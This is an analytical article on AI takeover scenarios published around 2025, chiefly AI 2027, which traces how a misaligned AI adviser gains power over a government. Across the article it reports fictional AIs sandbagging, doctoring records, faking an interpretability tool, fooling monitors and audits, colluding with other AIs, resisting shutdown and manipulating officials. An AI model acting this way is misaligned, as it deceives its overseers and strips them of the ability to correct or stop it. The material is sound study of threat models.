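# Misaligned AI as a trusted adviser to national leaders in the takeover scenarios of 2025

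## What an AI-adviser takeover scenario is

An AI-adviser takeover scenario is a story, set in the near future, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains power over a government by advising it. The company that built the system runs it on its own computers, and for much of the story people could still switch it off. They keep it on because it writes briefings, answers questions faster than any staff could and helps them gain an advantage over their rivals. Its advice also serves the system's own aims, and by the time anyone has reason to stop it, the people with the legal power to do so depend on it. Several such stories appeared in 2025. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which runs from mid-2025 to 2030.

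### The basic terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. A similar problem arises when a government job centre wants its caseworkers to get people into lasting work but rates them on cases closed, and some learn to focus on closing cases instead. Developers shape AI systems in a roughly similar way, by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and they cannot reliably check which goal the finished system has learned. A misaligned AI is not necessarily hostile. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-3 mostly tries to look good to the people who grade it. Its successor, Agent-4, understands that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them.

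A *takeover scenario* is a dated, concrete story of how AI systems could come to hold power that humans cannot take back. Defence planners write similar stories when they work through an invasion week by week, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their project to American military games about Taiwan. The scenarios include dates and job titles to provoke argument. A claim that cabinet-level officials will be talking to one particular system for hours a day in December 2027 is easier to dispute than a claim that AI might someday influence politicians.

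An *AI adviser* is an AI system that officials consult for analysis, briefings, drafts or recommendations, while the officials still formally make the decisions. For example, a ministry uses an AI adviser when a chatbot summarizes four thousand responses to a public consultation and the minister acts on the summary.

*Deference* means accepting a recommendation without checking it independently. Officials do this routinely and could not do their jobs otherwise. Health ministers, for example, do not rerun the statistics behind a vaccination schedule. *AI 2027* includes a simple case in which the advisers are human. In February 2027, a staffer drafts a memo setting out the President's options, from business as usual to nationalising the leading AI company. The President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue against nationalisation, and settles for extra security terms in a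 contract.

*Formal authority* is the legal right to decide, while *real authority* is effective control over the outcome. A mayor who signs the treasurer's budget every year without changing a line has formal authority over it, but the treasurer has most of the real authority. The mayor can take that real authority back as long as she can still follow the accounts and could find someone else to draw up a budget. Much of the dispute about AI advisers is about whether those two conditions would hold. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the company's AI still needs human permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, and the humans almost always give it.

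### Who wrote *AI 2027*, and how

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario online on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

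The scenario owes part of its standing to an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits that forecast with getting the following years broadly right, but he also lists misses. A relevant one is that Kokotajlo expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Kokotajlo's good record is chiefly on technology, while the adviser route is mostly a claim about politics.

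The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then worked out what would happen next, step by step, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again several times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-played governments, companies and AI systems over the coming months. Such exercises are good at exposing steps that make no sense to any participant. They are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do, since the players don't answer to voters or lawyers or risk their careers. The scenario's research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but not the behaviour of officials, so that part of the story is based on the exercises, the comments and the authors' judgement.

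OpenBrain is a fictional American company, three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It builds a series of AI systems called Agents, each of which helps to build the next. Agent-3 automates programming in March 2027, and Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher by September. Agent-5, which advises the government, arrives in November. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company, close enough behind OpenBrain that any pause looks dangerous. The Oversight Committee, a joint body of OpenBrain's leaders and government representatives, supervises the company from October 2027.

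The story splits into two endings when this committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the adviser plot follows. In the "slowdown" ending, the company changes course and humans keep control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and they endorse neither ending as a plan. Lifland gave some of the reasons for having two endings in an interview for *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The team wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending with a longer pause, which would work even if a few months were too short to fix the AI, but they could not make the geopolitics believable.

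### What kind of claim it makes

The authors say that they aim for predictive accuracy, but also that much of the scenario is guesswork. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large questions of rough timing, whether the AI would be misaligned, and how far the government would get involved. The authors know, however, that the finer details are individually improbable. For instance, they give the AI a specific set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of that set at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

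If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance. A long, detailed scenario will therefore almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even if its author is well informed at every step. But a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave out surprises. Lifland's example is a startling event with a 3 percent chance each month. It would never appear in such a scenario, though over two years it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange events.

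The authors also say their confidence drops sharply after 2026, and again once the AI systems in the story outthink people. They compare forecasting beyond that point to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. They are ["not particularly attached"](#) to this version of events and offered prizes for rival ones. In his introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo expresses the hope that the story will "rhyme with reality".

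Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent sceptic, called the scenario a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian. That is a fair enough description of the form, but an objection has to be aimed at a specific claim. The authors already agree that a particular meeting in December 2027 is unlikely, so pointing this out does not weaken the scenario. An objection would seriously weaken the race ending if it showed that senior officials would not come to rely on such a system, or that their reliance would not give it power.

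### How the dates have moved

The title has caused confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' modal, or single most likely, year for the arrival of AI at this level. Their medians, the dates with even odds on either side, were later. A forecaster's median is later than the mode when they think AI could take much longer than expected but not much less time. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across cognitive work, was 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, an earlier milestone, was 2030.

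Since then the forecasts have moved later, then part of the way back. In July 2025 the authors moved the median in their timelines forecast a year and a half later. A new model in December 2025 gave even later dates. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported its central values as May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. These appear to be Lifland's figures, since he told AXRP that the model's front page at first showed results from his own settings, which journalists then attributed to Kokotajlo. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the authors judged progress to be running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

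AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's latest revision, from August 2026, shortens the forecasts slightly again.

That update includes a simple calculation whose result depends heavily on a few inputs. It uses *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts *u* at 2 today, assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when *u* reaches 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain, though. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of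 4, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a study by the evaluation group METR, as roughly a floor, and starting there would lengthen the wait to nearly four years.

The group also graded its scenario against events and found that they were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The political forecasts have done worse than the technical ones. The group says its biggest error so far was its forecast of public attention to AI, at least on the survey measure it chose. It also concedes that China's government has not yet committed fully to the AI race, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. The group's new dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. That is a reasonable way to forecast technology,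 but it leaves out the choices of governments, which matter most to the adviser route.

Two other revisions affect that route more directly than the dates do. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman programmer. Lifland's median for a similar interval, starting from the automated coder, is now two years, and he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes ten or more. Officials would have longer to notice something wrong, but the AI would also have longer to build a record of good advice. Lifland also now expects several companies to be close competitors, whereas the scenario has one clear leader. A president might then have rival AI advisers to compare, though Lifland suspects, without much confidence, that a government would end up trusting one above the rest.

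### Why writers choose the adviser route

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI stays inside the company that built it, whereas older stories about dangerous AI often begin with the system copying itself out of the laboratory and hiding. Lifland explained this choice to AXRP and credited Kokotajlo with having long argued for it. Most advanced chips belong to a few companies, so an escaped AI would have little computing power and would soon fall behind the systems still inside. The more it spread, the more likely someone would be to spot it and rally others against it. An AI that stays keeps the company's computers and gains the company's trust. Its makers first let it guide their strategy, then use it to lobby, and officials who see colleagues getting more done with it want it too. Lifland allows that escape could make sense for a system that expects its makers to replace it soon and cannot shape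 its successor.

The adviser role gives writers of takeover stories a way to explain how an AI could gain power before it has physical force. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has no robots or army at the end of 2027. It might manage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through the existing political establishment. The robots come in 2028, from factories that governments have approved and paid workers have helped to build. Lifland dates the point of no return to late 2027, more than two years before the AI uses force against anyone.

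Nearly every early step can also be lawful. A company may lobby, an official may take advice, and a president may turn down a treaty. The writer doesn't need to explain how a large conspiracy stays hidden from the police, because there is hardly any crime to find. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is sure of getting away with it. The plot doesn't require extraordinary powers of persuasion either. AI 2027 maintains that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

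A drawback of the adviser scenario is that it depends heavily on human behaviour. It has to account for why so many busy, suspicious and competing people would go along, whereas a story about robot armies has to account for the factories. It is also hard to test, because for a long time a government with a patient misaligned adviser would look much like one with an excellent adviser. The doubters in *AI 2027* never have more than circumstantial evidence, and an observer could learn little either way from a calm year in a real capital. More useful evidence comes from studying each step separately, by asking whether officials do defer to AI systems, whether slanted advice gets past them, and how much control the AI gains when they accept it.

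## How AI 2027 moves its AI from company tool to government adviser

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI systems advise the company for about six months before senior officials can consult one directly. Until then, the President gets his advice about AI from people, including some who run OpenBrain. By the time a cabinet secretary talks to Agent-5, people have already made most of the choices that gave officials a scheming AI as an adviser.

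### May to August 2027: the company starts to defer

The government begins as a customer. Late in 2026 the Department of Defense starts buying more cyber, data-analysis and research work from OpenBrain, though its procurement process slows the integration. Very few people in Washington know how much progress the company has made. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland count 50 informed officials in January 2027, 15 of them in the White House, alongside 200 OpenBrain researchers.

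OpenBrain keeps the White House informed out of self-interest. The executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company, and it would resent having to find things out for itself. It can also help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. AI 2027 gives Congress and the courts one line in its notes, describing them as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. AI 2027 doesn't argue for this claim, although much of the later plot depends on it.

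In May the President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. They agree that AGI is probably close, disagree about what it would mean, and focus on keeping OpenBrain's secrets from China. The company's defence contract now requires a security clearance for everyone working on the models. During the vetting, staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because of fears that they might become whistleblowers.

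People at OpenBrain start deferring to Agent-3 in June, when it advises on how to divide up the company's resources and manage its relationship with the government. They are sceptical at first, but their scepticism fades over the following months because Agent-3 keeps finding ways to be useful and builds up a good record on short-term decisions. AI 2027 adds that Agent-3 is sycophantic, which makes it less helpful on decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate. A record of good decisions that play out within a week is weak evidence about decisions that play out over years, and the most important choices later in the story are of the slow kind.

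The government comes closest to this scepticism in August, when the speed of AI research finally alarms the White House. The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he worries that the AIs could be doing something similar. He wants to know whether they are entirely on America's side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command and control. He is right to ask, but the answer comes from OpenBrain, the company selling the AIs, which says that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. Five people from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's own AI testing body, are also in the informed circle, but they play no part in the scene.

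### October 2027: the vote on Agent-4

By September, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's day-to-day operations and its cybersecurity. The company's staff can barely follow the research, and they now oversee the AIs much as a board of directors oversees a company. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, then finds that when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its work gives it no reason to have. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

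AI 2027 is optimistic about humans detecting this sort of scheming. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch it.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, then tells the public that the company had been out of control but now has proper oversight.

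The Committee hears from the worried researchers, who want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would give away America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

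In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, so the endings differ by two members' votes. The AI does not address the meeting in either ending. The strongest arguments in its favor are that a Chinese company is two months behind and that OpenBrain already relies on it.

After the vote, OpenBrain changes a few lines in the document that sets out how its models should behave and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned.

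### November 2027: managed evidence and a refused pause

Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. After some debate about control, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November.

Agent-5 can read the company's email and internal chat. It learns from them what kind of evidence would make the Oversight Committee slow down or stop, and it makes sure that none appears. It also produces evidence that would lead the Committee to trust it more. In an example from the notes, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's internal states. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and anyone who questions it sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

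The monitoring system stays in place but no longer works. Agent-2 does most of the checking, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and it is hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor. People can read all of the code but cannot understand it.

In AI 2027, the Committee is not hard to win over. Its members had decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, and nothing bad had happened since. That does not quite fit the story's timeline, in which the Committee has existed only since October and has had a few weeks of good news, perhaps two months at most. Agent-5 shows the members prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants, lobbying the government and attacking China's networks. They are jubilant, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all of these areas.

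China, now three months behind, wants both countries to slow down. The General Secretary understands that an American superintelligence could bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public wants to negotiate.

OpenBrain's leaders talk the President out of it. "Why stop when we are winning?" they ask, and he nods. As with nationalisation in February, he is deferring to people. AI 2027 doesn't say that an AI influenced this, although Agent-3 had been advising on government relations since June and Agent-5 had just offered to lobby. The executives hardly needed prompting, since they were ahead in a race and expected to win it.

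In the same group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### December 2027 to 2030: from access to takeover

In December, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress gain direct access to Agent-5, though access is expensive and restricted. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. Copies running on extra-secure computers handle classified material. According to the notes, Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for those copies to pass on any secret the wider collective badly needs.

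Within a few months, Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government, and most senior officials trust it as an adviser. It gains this position through ordinary lobbying and politics, since AI 2027 deliberately leaves superpersuasion out of the plot. Agent-5 might be able to carry out a coup in December, but it holds back because it cares much more about reliability than speed. According to the notes, waiting a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it hopes to gain from space, while it could lose everything if a coup failed.

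By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. It convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises weapons that can counter them. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the AIs plan production and the usual regulations don't apply. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month.

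In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations. The treaty is a sham because the American and Chinese AIs had already agreed to support each other against the humans, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

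### The calendar of deference

According to AI 2027, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The table shows when the main steps happened relative to that month.

| Step in the race ending | Date | Months from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 begins to advise OpenBrain on strategy | June 2027 | 6 before |
| Agent-4 controls much of the company's daily work | September 2027 | 3 before |
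| Oversight Committee votes to keep Agent-4 | October 2027 | 2 before |
| OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally; the President refuses the pause | November 2027 | 1 before |
| Senior officials get direct access | December 2027 | same month |
| Most senior officials trust Agent-5 | "within a few months" | perhaps 2 to 5 after |
| Authorities almost always accept its recommendations | mid-2028 | about 6 after |
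| Factories produce a million robots a month | end of 2028 | about 12 after |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | mid-2030 | about 30 after |

The last plausible chance therefore passes about a month after Agent-5 starts work inside the company, in the same month that officials first get to talk to it. They do not fully trust it until some time in 2028. Taken at face value, this means that advice to the government comes too late to be the main cause of the loss. The earlier causes are OpenBrain's reliance on Agent-4, the Committee's vote, the deployment of a system that Agent-4 designed, and the President's decision to refuse the pause. Government representatives take part in the vote, so the fault is not the company's alone, but neither they nor the President are asking Agent-5 for advice yet.

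AI 2027 says people could probably still have shut Agent-5 down in December 2027. From January 2028, the officials with the authority to do so spend hours a day with the system and are less likely to want to shut it down. Agent-5 does not suddenly become physically able to resist that month, since the robots come many months later. "The last month" is therefore largely a forecast about officials. On this reading, the adviser role matters a great deal, because it keeps Agent-5 running through the first half of 2028 and then wins it the factories and weapons that make a shutdown hopeless.

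If, in December, the scenario's Congress had barred all officials from consulting Agent-5, OpenBrain would still have had a misaligned system with great autonomy, and its leaders would still have had influence with the President. They had won him over in November, before he had an AI adviser of his own. But Agent-5 would have had to work through a handful of executives, while generals and legislators judged the Chinese threat from other sources. A takeover would still have been possible, but slower and much less certain.

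AI 2027 also has a slowdown ending, in which the Committee votes against carrying on as before. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links the copies of Agent-4. It then questions isolated copies, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. Officials still come to rely on AI advice. By February 2028 the CEO runs most of his decisions past a new system called Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. At a summit in June, some American delegates wear earpieces that carry the advice of its successor, and the AIs on both sides in effect steer the talks.

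Leaders in the two endings are about equally ready to take an AI's advice. Humans keep control in the slowdown ending mainly because OpenBrain's researchers discover what Agent-4 is doing and then build something safer. In that ending, all members of the Oversight Committee can also read the logs of what the others ask the AI, a safeguard the race ending lacks. In the story, then, the decisions made from September to November 2027 determine whether the government's adviser is misaligned, and officials' deference determines how much power a misaligned adviser can get. If critics showed that real officials would defer much less, the plot from 2028 onwards would be less plausible, but the earlier failure inside the company would be just as plausible as before.

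AI Futures Project returned to the AI 2027 story in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. It also changes the point in the slowdown ending at which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

### Who resists, and what happens to them

The race ending contains more opposition than a summary of it suggests.

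- In July 2027 OpenBrain's American rivals push for immediate regulation to slow it down. They are too late, because the company already has the President's backing.
- In August a small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. They worry mainly that it might escape and ally with a foreign power, as Cortés allied with the Aztecs' enemies. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Nobody uses it in the race ending, where Agent-5 stays in its data centre and does nothing that looks like an emergency.
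- In October many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. The authors never say what the subpoenas turned up. Two months later, the most powerful members of Congress have access to Agent-5.
- Foreign governments hold summits to demand a pause. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China all take part, with no effect on OpenBrain.
- The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest.
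- The safety team goes on writing urgent memos after it loses the vote. The company ignores them.
- Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. Others call them Luddites if their reasons are ideological and dinosaurs if they are not, and rivals who do use it outperform them. The authors allow that Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official.
- A few people notice in December that Agent-5 plays down arguments against its own interests. Others ignore them, because they remember earlier AI scares that came to nothing.
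- In 2028 senior officers are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop. They put their discomfort aside because of what Agent-5 tells them about China.

AI 2027 accounts for bureaucracy, politics and distrust. Even at the height of Agent-5's influence, new medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration at a pace that the scenario calls excruciatingly slow, though faster than ever before. Agent-5 seldom has to win an argument with its opponents, because most of them arrive too late, lose to a competitor or settle for a partial measure.

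A better objection is that public opposition collapses too quickly. In July, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve. In October, after the leak, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. By the December holidays, the public mood is incredibly optimistic, and politics has become friendlier and less partisan. New apps and fast economic growth would have to bring about this change in about two months, right after a national scandal about an out-of-control AI.

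The race ending also omits the presidential election of November 2028, which takes up a good part of the slowdown ending. The authors may have thought the result irrelevant because Agent-5 is so entrenched by then. Their newer dates would make the election harder to leave out. In AI Futures Project's update from early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was about 15 months later than in the story. If each later step slipped by as much, humans would keep control until around March 2029, soon after a presidential inauguration, and the longer gaps that Lifland now expects between steps would push that date later still. Agent-5 would then have to win the trust of new officials, or keep it through a change of government.

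None of the characters in *AI 2027* has read a story like it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027* itself. Reading it might make an official slower to trust an AI adviser. It might also make an official quicker to trust one if the first few years with such advisers go well, since people in the story discount warnings about Agent-5 because they remember earlier warnings that did not come true.

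## How other scenarios of 2025 and early 2026 use AI advisers

In *AI 2027*, the American government has only one AI adviser worth having, and it pursues its own goals. In one later story, the AI is instead loyal to the head of the company that built it. In another, governments can choose between competing AIs. A paper from January 2025 describes states that lose control to AI systems that have no plan to take over.

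### An adviser loyal to one man

The AI Futures Project published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on 21 October 2025. Kastner keeps OpenBrain and most of the timeline from *AI 2027*. He assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. He admits that these assumptions are in tension, since developers who can't inspect an AI's goals will struggle to know whether they set them correctly. He also assumes that one company is far ahead and that a power-hungry man runs it. The group's members estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves.

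The chief executive is the first person to take the AI's advice. In July 2027 he starts using a version of Agent-3 that refuses no request and keeps no logs as a sounding board for company policy. He expects the government to panic soon and push him aside. He discusses with Agent-3 whether it could secretly make all of OpenBrain's AIs loyal to him, and the longer they talk, the more feasible the plan seems to him. In August he gets the last permissions he needs from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies, and copies of Agent-3 carry out the retraining. Agent-4 then appears to follow the company's rules while serving the chief executive, and passes this loyalty on to Agent-5.

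The Oversight Committee soon takes away his special access and decides company matters by vote, but Agent-4 can influence its members too. When some of them think about seizing more power, Agent-4 scares them off by exaggerating the risks. In early 2028 the Committee and Agent-5 lobby the government to merge all American AI computing power into a single project. The President does so under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets him direct private industry. Rival chief executives are suspicious and get permission to audit Agent-5 with their own AIs, but Agent-5 recognises the tests and defeats them. Officials think the remaining complaints come from envy, as some of them do.

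Agent-5 then builds up the chief executive as a public figure. It writes his speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. It helps other ambitious people in the same way, but it does better work for him and his allies, and it quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs or codes the algorithms of most social media sites, and gives good stories about him a little more reach than bad ones. After the 2028 election, a friendly new president makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other presidential advisers with people loyal to him, until he holds the real authority and the President's is only formal. China's diplomats settle the division of Earth and space with him before the two presidents meet and shake hands.

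This AI does what one of its developers wants, so it is not misaligned with him. But everyone else who consults it is in much the same position as the officials in *AI 2027*, because it does not have the goals they think it has. The story also adds a presidential appointee who passes on the AI's advice, so a president who refused to consult any AI would still get much of Agent-5's advice from him.

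### Why the military coup went

In an earlier draft, the chief executive took power in a military coup. Kastner wrote in the comments that he dropped the coup because an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the American military could probably also manage something less heavy-handed. His notes to the version published by AI Futures Project add that, even with a superintelligence's help, a coup might cause a lot of needless turmoil and resistance, and that Agent-5 would probably have to engineer a constitutional crisis to justify it, perhaps over the 2028 election.

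The notes also sketch a quicker legal route, based on how Gerald Ford became president in 1974 without having won a national election. Agent-5 finds or invents a scandal that makes the vice president resign. The President, who takes advice from a copy of Agent-5, nominates the chief executive as the replacement, and then the President has to leave office too. The notes don't mention that both houses of Congress would have to confirm the nomination.

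In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Kastner draws on, a head of state could use strategic advice from AI to put loyal systems into the military and work out which of them would help him seize power.

Kastner's reason for preferring politics holds only if the AI is exceptional at both warfare and politics. Defeating an army with robots is largely a matter of engineering and tactics, and an AI might master those without being able to make one businessman more powerful than the President. Many of the comments were about whether the AI would have both skills.

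### Doubts about the AI's political skill

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed, with low confidence, that slightly biased media and a little sabotage would multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. The commenter argued that many people push hard to get or keep power, so a large shift takes forceful action, and the losers would notice. If the chief executive had a 1 percent chance without such help, multiplying his odds by ten would raise it to about 9 percent. Agent-5 would have to multiply his odds by 99 to give him an even chance.

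The same commenter compared Agent-5 with TikTok, which a few years ago could also have adjusted what millions of people saw. The commenter doubted that TikTok could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, even one who started from as strong a position as the chief executive. An AI that tried harder would have to manipulate the media fairly openly and then discredit anyone who complained. Unlike the plan in the story, this would depend on a successful cover-up.

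A defender whom Kastner calls Daniel, presumably Kokotajlo, replied that Agent-5 need only be as good at politics as the best humans. A single robot would need miraculous fighting skill to beat the US Army, but a million merely expert robots could probably do it, and Agent-5 is a collective of millions. Kastner had imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, but he tentatively agreed that top human skill might be enough for an AI that knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. He added that the chief executive starts with power and prestige.

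The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If that is 10 percent, a tenfold increase in the odds raises it to about 53 percent. The sceptic had an answer to this too, arguing that a 10 percent chance of a chief executive taking over without a secretly loyal AI is alarming in itself, and that the secret loyalty is a distraction.

Another participant pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027. The sceptic accepted the correction and said that, at that level, the plan would succeed more often than not. The sceptic also mentioned acquaintances who reject near-magical political abilities in the first few years of very fast AI progress, some because they doubt that political skill would improve so quickly and others because they doubt that extreme skill would be so useful. The sceptic had little sympathy for either view but was still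 unsure how much Agent-5 could do.

These doubts damage the chief executive's story more than *AI 2027*. As the sceptic noted, the political feat in *AI 2027* is fairly modest. The race with China continues, and the sceptic thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of that happening without any AI manipulation. In the later story, Agent-5 has to change who holds power.

Another commenter in the thread complained of a missing mechanism, saying that research shows AI can nudge large groups of people, but not that it can get a particular person to do a particular thing, except perhaps through blackmail. A further comment suggests that an AI inside a company might influence decisions without much persuasion. It could bias experiments to support the decision it wants, for example by making a safer option look unworkable. This seems a more plausible source of influence than speeches and social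 media posts, since the executives would be responding sensibly to false evidence.

The chief executive may also be wrong to believe that the AI is loyal to him. Kastner concedes that a takeover by a man with a loyal AI looks the same from the outside as one in which the AI exploits him and later turns on him. A commenter added that Agent-4 has to learn how to instill the secret loyalty in its successor without the company's monitors noticing, and that the same skill would let it instill any other goal.

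### Rival AIs and a more competent government

A reader of the Substack edition asked for more versions, including one with a president in the chief executive's place and one with two or three rival companies of roughly equal ability. AI Futures Project published a scenario with close rivals on 11 January 2026, written by Steven Veld with Kokotajlo and Lifland heavily involved in choosing the events. None of the companies' leaders is trying to become a dictator. OpenBrain's rivals are called NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists when the government tries to shut it down. Veld also makes three smaller changes to *AI 2027*: AI systems are slightly easier to align, the US government is somewhat more competent, and persuasion plays a larger part.

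The government starts paying attention months earlier. In the spring of 2027, a NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. The system had identified the risk but had not reported it. After protests in several states, Congress requires companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

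When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. In a week, the two AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3, which is aligned, becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides that it cannot keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4.

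In the race ending of *AI 2027*, inconclusive evidence leads to the opposite decision. Part of the difference is competence, since the government in Veld's story commissions its own tests instead of leaving the question to the company. The other part is that Washington has a second AI. Agent-4 itself reasons that the United States and China can cut it off because they have a good substitute, whereas most countries have none.

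By then there is also a copy of Agent-4 in China. Agent-4 let Chinese hackers steal it from OpenBrain, and the copy formed an alliance with Deep-1, another misaligned AI, which already runs most of DeepCent's work. When Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the American test results, it subtly encourages them to doubt the findings. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3, and that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. This explanation appeals to China's leaders, who already believed that America wanted to dominate the world. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, because Agent-4 might sabotage the company and Deep-1, soon renamed Deep-2, is now almost as capable.

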